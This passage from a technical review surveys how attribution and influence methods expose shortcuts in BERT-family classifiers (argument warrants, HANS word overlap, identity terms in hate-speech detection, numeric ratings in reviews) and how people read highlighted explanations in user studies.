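Niven and Kao then tested a broader hypothesis, that BERT chooses a warrant without considering the argument. BERT's best run reached 71% when trained and tested on the warrants alone. Adding the claim raised the best result by two points, and adding the reason instead raised it by four. Niven and Kao add these gains to get 77% and conclude that cues account for BERT's entire performance. The sum is fragile because it uses the best of many runs. The median run got worse with more information, falling from 67.5% with warrants alone to 50.3% with the claim added and 57.4% with the reason added.

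Their balanced test set is better evidence. It contains a second copy of every item, with the claim negated and the other warrant correct. A model that uses only the warrants chooses the same one both times, so it gets exactly one copy right. After training on the original data, BERT had a median accuracy of 50.5% on this set, and its best run reached 53.3%.

The result confirms that BERT's choice hardly depended on whether the claim was negated. Niven and Kao's conclusion that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension" is stronger than this result supports, because a model that matched claims and warrants by topic but ignored negation would also score 50%. Training on negated items raised accuracy above chance, but Niven and Kao attribute the gain to other statistical patterns that connect claims with warrants.

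A saliency map could have highlighted "not" but could not have shown whether the model understood the argument. "Not" reverses the meaning of a warrant, so even a model that understood the argument should give the word a high score.

### Word overlap in inference

The next shortcut is a relation between two sentences, which makes it even harder to see in token scores. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that inference models predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. Such a model would predict that "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The doctor paid the actor". They suspected this partly because 2,158 pairs in MNLI's training data support the rule and only 261 contradict it. In 133 of the 261, only the premise contains a negation, so a model could handle them with a separate rule about negation.

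McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a test set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises. The overlap rule therefore gives the right answer for only half of the pairs.

BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, had an accuracy of about 84% on ordinary MNLI pairs. On HANS, it classified nearly all the true entailments correctly but did far worse than chance on the non-entailments. Its accuracy was 0% when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". It did not always predict entailment, however. It recognised non-entailment 49% of the time for pairs like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The doctor resigned".

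The difficulty of the sentences does not explain BERT's one-sided errors, because crowd workers averaged 76% and did about equally well on both halves. To test whether BERT was able to represent the difference between subject and object, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new pairs of the same types to the MNLI training data, an increase of about 8%. The retrained BERT did very well on HANS and kept its accuracy on MNLI. The architecture could therefore learn the distinction, but the original data contained too few examples that required it.

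Retraining might also have taught BERT only the templates. McCoy and colleagues checked this by withholding some types of sentence from the added data. BERT did well on withheld sentences that began with adverbs such as "certainly" or "probably". But its accuracy was 0% on withheld passive sentences that entailed the hypothesis. This was probably because the added data still contained passive sentences that didn't entail it, so BERT may have learned another shortcut, that a passive premise means no entailment. On an outside dataset of comparisons between animals, people and objects, the extra training helped greatly with short sentences but only modestly with long ones.

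An invented classifier shows why token scores display this pattern poorly. Suppose it predicts entailment (1) if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and otherwise 0. For "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", the output is 1. Occlusion then gives these scores:

| Deleted word | Words of the hypothesis still in the premise | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
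| "doctor", "visited" or "lawyer" in the premise | not all | 0 | 1 |
| "the" in the premise | all, because "the" occurs twice | 1 | 0 |
| any word in the hypothesis | all | 1 | 0 |

The map accurately shows the effect of each deletion, but it makes the classifier appear to ignore the hypothesis. Only a reader who already knew about the overlap rule would recognise it in the map.

### Influential training examples

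One alternative is to explain a prediction by the training examples that led to it. Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, did this for BERT (Contrast-CAT is the work of a different Han). An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example had a slightly larger weight in training. The score of training example i is

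s(i) = ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. For the test text, the loss treats the model's own prediction as correct. A positive score means that removing the example from the training data should make the model less confident in this prediction.

The mathematics guarantees accurate estimates only for convex models trained to convergence, and BERT doesn't meet these conditions. Han and colleagues therefore checked the scores by retraining. Removing the 10% of training examples with the most positive scores lowered confidence by 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for inference, whereas removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% for sentiment and raised it by 0.1% for inference. The estimates are also slow to compute, taking about ten minutes for one test text even with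 eight of BERT's twelve layers frozen and only 10,000 training examples.

BERT correctly predicted entailment for a HANS pair with the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The influential training examples for this prediction looked quite different from a saliency map. The most influential pairs were about unrelated subjects such as price caps, but in all of them the premise and hypothesis shared many words. This suggests that BERT may have reached the right answer from word overlap rather than by understanding the passive.

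Han and colleagues measured the pattern by fitting a quadratic curve to the relation between influence and overlap. The coefficient is large if the most influential training examples, whether they support or oppose the prediction, have high overlap. It averaged 0.0033 for HANS pairs and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MNLI pairs. But it was almost the same for HANS pairs that BERT labelled as entailment and those it labelled as non-entailment, so the pattern does not show when overlap determined the answer. Han and colleagues call it a necessary but not a sufficient condition. They were also testing a hypothesis that McCoy and colleagues had already proposed, so their work is more an illustration of the shortcut than a discovery of it.

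Han and colleagues also compared influence functions with signed gradient times input. They removed one token from the test text and counted how many of the most influential 0.1% of training examples remained in that group.

| Removed token | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Highest positive score | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Median score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Most negative score | 75.6% | 33.0% |

They expected that removing the token with the highest score would change the influential examples most, because that token supposedly supports the prediction most. This happened for sentiment but not for inference, so they conclude that the two kinds of explanation disagree on inference. The disagreement may be narrower, because on both tasks, removing the token with the highest or lowest score changed the influential examples more than removing the median token did. Gradient times input may therefore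 have found tokens that mattered but given some of them the wrong sign, as it seems to have done in Bastings and colleagues' tests with planted words.

### Identity terms in hate-speech classifiers

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) relied more on attribution in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*. They fine-tuned BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and separately on sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. Only about 8% of the Gab training posts counted as hateful. Words such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black" are common in hateful posts but also in harmless text, and they hypothesized that BERT gives too much weight to the words themselves.

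The list of 25 identity terms came from a simpler classifier that counts words, where the most heavily weighted words are easy to look up. Kennedy and colleagues then used a method called Sampling and Occlusion (SOC) to find out whether BERT also gave these terms much weight. For each term, SOC

1. replaces the words around it with samples from a language model,
2. computes the logit for "hate" minus the logit for "not hate",
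3. masks the term with padding and computes the difference again,
4. averages the fall over many samples.

Because the surrounding words vary, the score estimates what the term contributes regardless of context. The 20 words with the highest average scores in BERT included "jews", "islam", "mexican", "muslim" and many slurs. The list also included "nitrous" and "nihon", which begin with the same two letters as a slur, so BERT's tokenizer may have given them the same first piece as the slur. Few people would have suspected these two words, which is an argument for averaging scores over a whole dataset.

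To measure the consequences, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* documents that contained the 25 terms and assumed that none was hateful. The Gab classifier still labelled 22% of them as hate speech. But newspaper articles differ from Gab posts in many other ways, so this figure alone does not show that the identity terms caused these errors.

Removing the terms from the training and test texts provides better evidence, because accuracy on the news texts rose from 77.8% to 89.8%. But the classifier also became worse at detecting real hate speech, because it could no longer see whom a post was about. Kennedy and colleagues therefore kept the terms and added a penalty to the training loss:

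total loss = classification loss + α × Σ φ(w)²,

where φ(w) is the SOC score of identity term w, the sum runs over the terms in the text, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented example, "Muslim" adds 2 to the logit difference in every context and another 3 next to an insult. If 10% of the sampled contexts contain an insult, the term's score is 2.3. Training can reduce the score to 0.3 by eliminating the general effect while keeping the effect of the combination.

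They also tried penalising plain occlusion scores, which are computed without changing the surrounding words. Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021) later repeated the experiments in *Reproducibility Report*, starting from the original code. The table gives both sets of results for the Gab classifier, in per cent. F1 measures how well the classifier detects hate speech on Gab.

| Training | F1, original | F1, repeated | News accuracy, original | News accuracy, repeated |
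|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 67.9 | 60.1 | 77.8 | 70.5 |
| Identity terms removed | 63.4 | 57.8 | 89.8 | 84.4 |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 56.5 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 64.2 | 83.2 | 74.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 66.7 | – | 90.1 | – |

In both sets of experiments, accuracy on the news texts rose sharply when the researchers removed the terms or penalised their occlusion scores, which is good evidence that the terms caused many of the false alarms. The evidence for SOC in particular is weaker. With α = 0.1, it had the best F1 both times, but its gain on the news texts fell from 5.4 points to 4.1, and the standard deviations were about 5 points. On Stormfront with α = 1, news accuracy rose from 92.3% to 95.4% in Kennedy and colleagues' experiments but fell from 91.9% to 90.9% in Purohit and colleagues'.

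After the penalised training, "muslim" fell 1,855 places in the ranking of SOC scores and "poisoned" rose 357. The fall is weak evidence of success because the training directly penalised those scores. The news texts are a more independent test. A more direct test would replace "Muslim" with a word such as "local" in the same article and rerun the same classifier, since this changes neither the model nor the style of the text.

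The choice of attribution method also matters when a developer looks for such terms. In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection*, Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022) found that only two algorithms gave faithful explanations that matched human expectations. Gradient-based methods and attention gave inconsistent results, and they question the value of both for detecting hate speech. Yet the gradient norm succeeded on planted shortcuts in BERT. A developer would therefore do well to confirm a suspicious term by replacing it, whichever method found it.

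### Scores for a whole dataset

Kennedy and colleagues knew which words to check, but attribution can also suggest a hypothesis when the developer has none. The difficulty is that nobody can read thousands of saliency maps. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, therefore group texts by the words that mattered to the classifier:

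1. Compute the gradient norm of every token in every text.
2. Represent each text by a vector with one entry per vocabulary item. The entry is the item's highest score in that text, or zero if the item does not occur.
3. Keep the five largest entries, set the others to zero, and scale the vector to length one.
4. Cluster the vectors with k-means, which groups vectors that lie close together.
5. List the words with the highest average score in each cluster.

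If the top scores in two reviews are for "3", "/" and "10", the reviews end up close together even if they otherwise have little in common.

Ebert and colleagues first tested this on film-review sentences with token pairs planted using the method of Bastings and colleagues. Among the sentences that BERT assigned to one class, 227 contained such a pair, and clustering the attribution scores put exactly these 227 in a separate group. But clustering BERT's final [CLS] vectors worked equally well, so this test doesn't show that attribution scores are necessary.

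The advantage appeared on real reviews when Ebert and colleagues divided 2,500 IMDB reviews that BERT had classified as negative into five clusters. The top words in four clusters were words like "awful", "boring" and "worst". In the fifth, they were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". Ross and colleagues had found the same film-rating pattern with contrastive edits, but clustering revealed it without anyone specifying ratings in advance.

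A search with fixed text patterns found 245 reviews with a numerical rating, about 10% of the sample. The table compares the clusters with those from three representations that don't use attribution. Precision is the share of reviews in the best cluster that contain a rating, and recall is the share of the 245 reviews that are in that cluster.

| Representation of the reviews | Precision | Recall |
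|---|---|---|
| Attribution scores | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Words weighted by association with the predicted class | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Average token embedding | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Final [CLS] vector | 0.12 | 0.58 |

Ratings were hardly more common in the other three clusters than in the sample as a whole. Word counts failed because a digit such as "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews, so it is only weakly associated with either label.

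Half of the reviews with ratings were not in the attribution cluster, mostly because their top five words included at most one digit. BERT may have relied less on the rating in these reviews. If so, changing the rating should reverse BERT's label more often inside the cluster than outside it. If it does not, the clusters describe the attribution scores but not what determines the predictions.

Ebert and colleagues also examined a BERT classifier for toxic Wikipedia comments. The classifier gave the harmless sentence "This is disrespectful to gay and all other people" a toxicity probability of 0.85. Among 487 test comments containing "gay", they found groups of non-toxic comments in which words such as "homosexual" and "LGBT" also scored highly. The classifier's response to "gay" may therefore depend on the surrounding words, and an average score for "gay" would hide this.

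Another cluster consisted of non-toxic comments that all began with "redirect talk:", a prefix found in more than 1% of the test set. A person would be unlikely to think of testing this prefix because it has nothing to do with toxicity. Adding it to a few hundred toxic comments would show whether the prefix alone makes BERT predict "non-toxic", which the cluster does not establish.

### Layer roles in question answering

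In the next case, the scores led to hypotheses that still need confirmation. In *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) studied what each layer of BERT-base does when the model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They fine-tuned one model on SQuAD and another on DuoRC, which has longer passages.

For each layer, they applied integrated gradients to the vectors entering it, using a zero baseline and 50 steps. They scored each word by the length of its attribution vector and kept the five highest-scoring words in the passage. Then they counted how many of these were part of the answer, how many also occurred in the question, and how many were within five words of the answer.

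| Share of top-five words | SQuAD, first layer | SQuAD, last layer | DuoRC, first layer | DuoRC, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer words | 27.0% | 34.6% | 35.1% | 44.4% |
| Question words | 22.9% | 12.0% | 17.9% | 6.0% |
| Words near the answer | 9.5% | 13.7% | 27.5% | 33.7% |

Ramnath and colleagues conclude that the early layers connect the question with the passage, while the later layers focus on the context and the answer. The fall in question words supports this on both datasets. The trend for words near the answer is less clear. On DuoRC, their share was about 31% in the eighth layer, 16% in the eleventh and 34% in the twelfth.

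The counts also refer to positions, not words. In later layers, a high score at an answer word may reflect information about the question that attention has moved there. A fall in the share of question words could mean that the model no longer uses the question, or that it has already copied the relevant information to other positions.

For questions beginning with "how many" or "how much", other numbers in the passage took up more of the top five words in later layers, rising on SQuAD from 5.6% in the first layer to 15.5% in the last. Ramnath and colleagues consider these numbers confusing and ask how BERT can still answer 87% of such questions exactly right. In one example, the answer was "eight", but "four" and "second" also scored highly.

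Two features of the measurement may explain this. The definition includes the correct answer, which is usually a number, so the figure can rise because the answer scores more highly. The scores are also lengths, so they have no sign. BERT chooses the answer by comparing positions in the passage, and a rival such as "four" can score highly because it lowers the probability of "eight". High scores for rival numbers would then be a normal part of the comparison rather than a sign of confusion.

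Ramnath and colleagues based the layer roles on these counts and on plots of the internal vectors. One way to test these roles is to block attention between the question and the passage in the first four layers, then in the last four, and compare the loss of accuracy. If early layers do most of the matching, blocking attention there should reduce accuracy more. For the number questions, replacing "four" with another number or with an ordinary word would show whether it competes with "eight".

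### Stable scores in a clinical model

In *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (June 2026), Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues apply layer scores to medical data with ModernBERT. They compared how well several encoders distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. ModernBERT did best on ADNI, the dataset used for training, with 72.4% accuracy. Without further training, it reached only 55% on BrainLAT, a dataset with different patients and protocols.

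Mamalakis and colleagues note that attribution methods disagree with each other and that individual units in a language model respond to several unrelated things. They address the second problem with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature then stands for one concept. They apply six attribution methods to ModernBERT's last layer, with and without the autoencoder, and train another network to combine the results into a single set of scores.

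The evaluation measures how sparse the scores are, meaning how concentrated they are on a few features, and how stable they are when the input or output changes slightly. The combined method with the autoencoder had much better input stability than an ordinary gradient-based method. On ADNI, its input stability measure was 1.6 for patients and 1.0 for controls, compared with 5.6 for both groups with the gradient-based method (lower is better). But the autoencoder's training loss included the same stability and sparseness measures, so the comparison favours the combined method, much as the selection step favours Contrast-CAT in deletion tests.

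Stable scores also don't show what a diagnosis depends on. They can still highlight, say, a phrase that only one clinic uses in its records. The drop to 55% on BrainLAT makes such a shortcut worth investigating, though differences between the patients could also explain it. To confirm a finding, researchers could trace the highest-scoring features back to entries in the patient data, change those entries and see whether the predicted diagnosis changes. Clinicians could check that each altered record remains medically possible.

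### The test for "nurse"

The "nurse" map suggests a similar hypothesis, that "her" makes BERT predict a nurse. The basic test is to run BERT on "The [MASK] rushed to the emergency room to see her patient" and again with "his" in place of "her". Unlike most deletion tests, this gives BERT sentences that are complete except for the word it has to predict, as in its pretraining. Each pronoun is a single token, so the swap doesn't change the position of any other word.

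Comparing only the probability of "nurse" could be misleading, because "man" and "father" may take a larger share with "his" than "woman", "mother" and "girl" do with "her" (22.8% together). Comparing "nurse" with "doctor" removes this effect:

effect = ln[p(nurse)/p(doctor)] with "her" − ln[p(nurse)/p(doctor)] with "his".

With "her", the ratio is 4.71. Wallace and colleagues do not give the probabilities for "his". If they were 12% for "nurse" and 40% for "doctor" (invented numbers), the ratio would be 0.3 and the effect would be 1.55 + 1.20 = 2.75, which means that swapping the pronouns would change the odds of "nurse" against "doctor" by a factor of almost 16. If the ratio stayed near 4.7, BERT would prefer "nurse" with either pronoun, and the high score for "her" would have to reflect something else, such as ruling out "man".

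The map also marks "emergency", so a fuller test would vary the setting as well:

| | "her" | "his" |
|---|---|---|
| "rushed to the emergency room to see … patient" | original sentence | pronoun changed |
| "rushed to the meeting room to see … client" | setting changed | both changed |

If the effect of the pronoun is equally large in both rows, BERT associates "her" with "nurse" over "doctor" in general. If it is much larger in the first row, the association depends on the hospital setting. Changing "emergency" alone would then separate its effect from that of "patient".

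A developer would need to test many sentences, not just one, to support a claim about how BERT treats gender. The sentences should use different verbs, settings and pairs of occupations, and the developer should choose them before seeing any results. Each occupation must be a single token, because one [MASK] can stand for only one token. As a control, the developer can also test pairs such as "cat" and "dog", where swapping "her" for "his" should have little effect. RoBERTa needs its own test because its training data is different.

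## Reporting an explanation and how readers take it

Developers usually present a confirmed finding about BERT as highlighted text. The highlights might help readers predict the model's answers, make better decisions with its advice, or trust it more. Experiments that measure these effects separately have found that one can occur without the others.

### Predicting and manipulating BERT

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked 173 crowd workers to figure out how a classifier separates genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. People have few useful intuitions about this task and classify about 60% of the reviews correctly, compared with 89.8% for a fine-tuned BERT and 87.8% for logistic regression, a linear model that gives each word a fixed weight.

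Each participant saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. For each training review, they

1. guessed whether the model had labelled it genuine or fake,
2. saw the model's answer and confidence and, except in the control groups, highlighted words,
3. edited the review for up to three minutes to lower the model's confidence, without changing the guest's experience. The answer, confidence and highlights updated as they typed.

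The test reviews had no highlights, so they measured what participants had learned about the model.

Two groups saw explanations from a "student", a linear model trained to copy BERT's answers on about 13,700 other reviews. It agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. One group saw highlights based on the student's word weights. The other saw these highlights and a list of the 20 words with the largest weights for each class. The table shows the results for BERT in per cent, with about 25 people per group.

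| Explanation during training | Correct guesses | Predictions flipped, training | Predictions flipped, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| LIME | 56.4 | 14.4 | 7.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6 | 23.6 | 13.6 |
| Student's highlights | 60.5 | 32.2 | 21.3 |
| Student's highlights and word list | 55.7 | 40.6 | 31.6 |

No explanation significantly improved the guesses. Integrated gradients helped participants flip predictions while the highlights were on the screen, but almost all of this advantage disappeared in the test. LIME did not help at either stage, although participants followed it closely, making 67% of their first word substitutions among the top fifth of highlighted words.

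Only the word list clearly improved the test results, by an estimated 18.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.8 to 26.6). The estimate for the student's highlights alone was 7.3 points (−0.8 to 15.4). One likely reason is that a word list can be applied to other reviews, while a highlight concerns only one. The list also provides words to insert, whereas highlights can only mark words already in the review.

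The highlights in the logistic regression groups are faithful by construction, because their word weights are the model's actual parameters. They raised the share of flipped predictions in training from 8.2% to 36.7%, but in the test the share was 15.0% without highlights and 16.0% with them. Guessing hardly improved either, from 53.1% to 54.5%. People can therefore fail to learn from a faithful explanation, so the weak results for LIME and integrated gradients on BERT are not evidence that these methods are unfaithful. The groups were also small, and for integrated gradients the data are compatible with a gain of up to 9 points in flipped test predictions.

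### Making decisions with RoBERTa's advice

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) measured whether highlights improve the decisions people make with a model's help. They point out that earlier studies found improvements on tasks where the model was much better than people. In one experiment with fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with help, but the model alone scored 87.0%. In such cases, anything that makes people follow the model more often raises their accuracy, even if they understand nothing about the model.

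Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. Participants judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, with advice from a RoBERTa classifier that was right about 42 of the 50. They earned five cents per correct answer and a bonus for exceeding 90%, which they could not get by copying RoBERTa. A third task used law-school admission questions with explanations written by people. The study recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 per condition remained after screening. For the reviews, the conditions were:

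- no advice,
- RoBERTa's answer and confidence,
- the same, plus LIME highlights for the predicted class,
- the same, plus LIME highlights for both classes,
- an "adaptive" version that highlighted the second class only when RoBERTa's confidence was below its median,
- the adaptive version with phrases that a researcher had picked by hand.

On beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy working alone, 89% with RoBERTa's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights for the predicted class. The last two figures do not differ significantly (p = 0.24). On all three tasks, no kind of explanation was significantly better than showing the confidence alone.

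Opposite effects can cancel out in these averages. On beer reviews, highlights for the predicted class raised readers' accuracy when RoBERTa was right and lowered it when RoBERTa was wrong. If the highlights raised accuracy by 1 point on the 42 correct answers and lowered it by 5 points on the 8 wrong ones (invented numbers), the net change would be 0.84 × 1 − 0.16 × 5 = 0.04 points.

On book reviews, however, the same highlights improved people's accuracy where RoBERTa was wrong by 5% compared with showing only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of these mistakes were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on RoBERTa less. But with only eight mistakes per dataset, a few unusual reviews could have produced either result. The claim that highlights make people accept wrong advice is therefore plausible but not general.

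Skimming may contribute to the problem. Among participants who mentioned using the highlights, 27% on beer reviews and 32% on book reviews said they did so to read faster. Someone who reads only a highlighted favourable opening can miss a negative verdict at the end.

### Trust and approval

Participants' opinions of the explanations did not reliably indicate whether the explanations improved their decisions. On beer reviews, 70% found the assistance useful when it included the hand-picked phrases, compared with 57% when they saw only the model's answer and confidence. On book reviews, the figures were 65% and 49%. Bansal and colleagues did not test these differences for significance. The phrases did not significantly improve decisions on either dataset.

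Bansal and colleagues chose RoBERTa with LIME for their study after human judges had ranked this combination's explanations highest. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that plausible explanations can be unfaithful to the model therefore applies to this study.

*B-cos LM* (2025) presents a modified language model that is meant to be easier to explain. Five annotators rated explanations for 50 news and hate-speech texts from 1 to 5 on how well they understood each explanation and how much they agreed with it. They rated the modified model's explanations significantly higher than those from three methods applied to ordinary BERT. Because the annotators did not have to predict, edit or decide anything, the ratings are evidence that the explanations are plausible, but not that readers would understand the modified model better or use it more safely.

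### How the display changes perceived importance

Readers can also misjudge the scores themselves. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowd workers 150 short English review sentences with coloured words and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The scores behind the colours were random, so the only information about importance was the depth of the colour.

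Colour had by far the strongest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They were higher too for words with strong sentiment, in shorter sentences and later in the session.

Some participants rated words by their own sense of what should matter instead of by the highlighting. One rated a full stop 3 despite its red colour because they could not see why it would matter. This is risky with BERT because attribution methods sometimes rank punctuation highly. A reader who ignores an odd highlight may miss the only visible sign that the model relies on a shortcut.

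Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and confirmed the effects of word length, sentence length and time. A third study, with 60 participants, used integrated gradients from an English sentiment model instead of random scores. Word length still had an effect, but the effects of sentence length and time were no longer significant.

The third study also tested two corrections:

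- **Bar charts** show each score as a bar in a separate area, so a long word does not get more colour. They removed the effect of word length.
- **Colour correction** uses the ratings from the first study to predict which words people will overrate or underrate, then lightens or darkens them. It removed the effect of time but replaced the word-length bias with a different one.

Most of the other biases remained with both bar charts and corrected colours. Bar charts seem safer because they leave the scores unchanged, whereas a corrected colour no longer corresponds directly to the score.

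The colours of neighbouring words can also affect how important a word seems. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023), in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, collected ratings from 100 people on Wikipedia sentences. Of these, 64 saw random scores and 36 saw SHAP values from BART, another pretrained language model. With random scores, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase made the word seem less important.

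With SHAP values, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead of the left, and could go in either direction. A fixed correction would therefore be hard to design, and Jacovi and colleagues did not test one. They question whether explanations should show scores word by word. A developer could instead mask "New York" as a unit, or add its two scores if the method divides a total among the words, but whether readers would interpret phrase scores more accurately is untested.

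### What a report has to state

A better display still does not let anyone reproduce the scores. Sarpong and Commey divide their ten-item checklist into three blocks:

- **The question:** the model and the output explained; what counts as a feature and how the display transforms the scores; the baseline.
- **The method:** what represents a missing feature; the path or sampling scheme; the axioms that hold; the approximation error and random seeds.
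- **The evidence:** at least one check with randomised weights or labels; at least one measure each of faithfulness and stability; the known ways in which the method can fail.

The list is a proposal, not an agreed standard, and its two worked examples explain a credit-risk model and an image classifier. For BERT and RoBERTa, it also needs to cover the treatment of special tokens and the exact checkpoint, meaning the saved set of weights, because "BERT" can refer to several pretrained versions and any number of fine-tuned copies.

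The table applies an adapted list to the "nurse" map that Wallace and colleagues published.

| Item | What a report should state | What the paper states for the "nurse" map |
|---|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint | Exact weights and tokenizer | "BERT", without size or version |
| Output explained | Logit, probability or loss, and for which class | Loss for the model's own answer, "nurse" |
| Method | Name, settings and software version | Plain gradient, without a software version |
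| Reduction and display | Norm or signed sum, handling of word pieces, colour scale | L2 norm, without numerical scores or a colour scale |
| Baseline input or replacement | The exact token or vector | Not needed for a plain gradient |
| Special tokens | Whether they receive scores and affect the colour scale | Visible in the map, but with no account of their treatment |
| Seeds | Number of trained copies or sampling runs, and the variation between them | Nothing |
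| Test of faithfulness | Test, control and result | None |

The paper clearly states the output, the method and the reduction, which many reports leave out. It doesn't name the checkpoint, but it prints the five most probable words with their probabilities, so a reader could run several versions of BERT and look for one that gives "nurse" 47.1%. The capital letter in "The" suggests a version that distinguishes upper and lower case, although the interface may just repeat what the user typed.

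Even with the right checkpoint, the reader could compare the maps only by eye, and the colours depend on a scale that isn't given. Suppose, for illustration, that [SEP] scores 1.0, "her" 0.5 and "emergency" 0.4. If the software divides every score by the largest one, "her" appears at half intensity, but if it leaves out the special tokens first, "her" appears at full intensity, although its gradient is the same. In Schuff and colleagues' experiments, depth of colour was the main influence on how important people thought a word was, so readers of the second map would probably think that BERT relied more heavily on "her".

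The caption claims more than a gradient norm can support. It could instead read: "The loss for 'nurse' is especially sensitive to small changes in the embeddings of 'her' and 'emergency'." If the developer has also run the pronoun swap, its result belongs next to the map, because readers can understand it without knowing what a gradient is.
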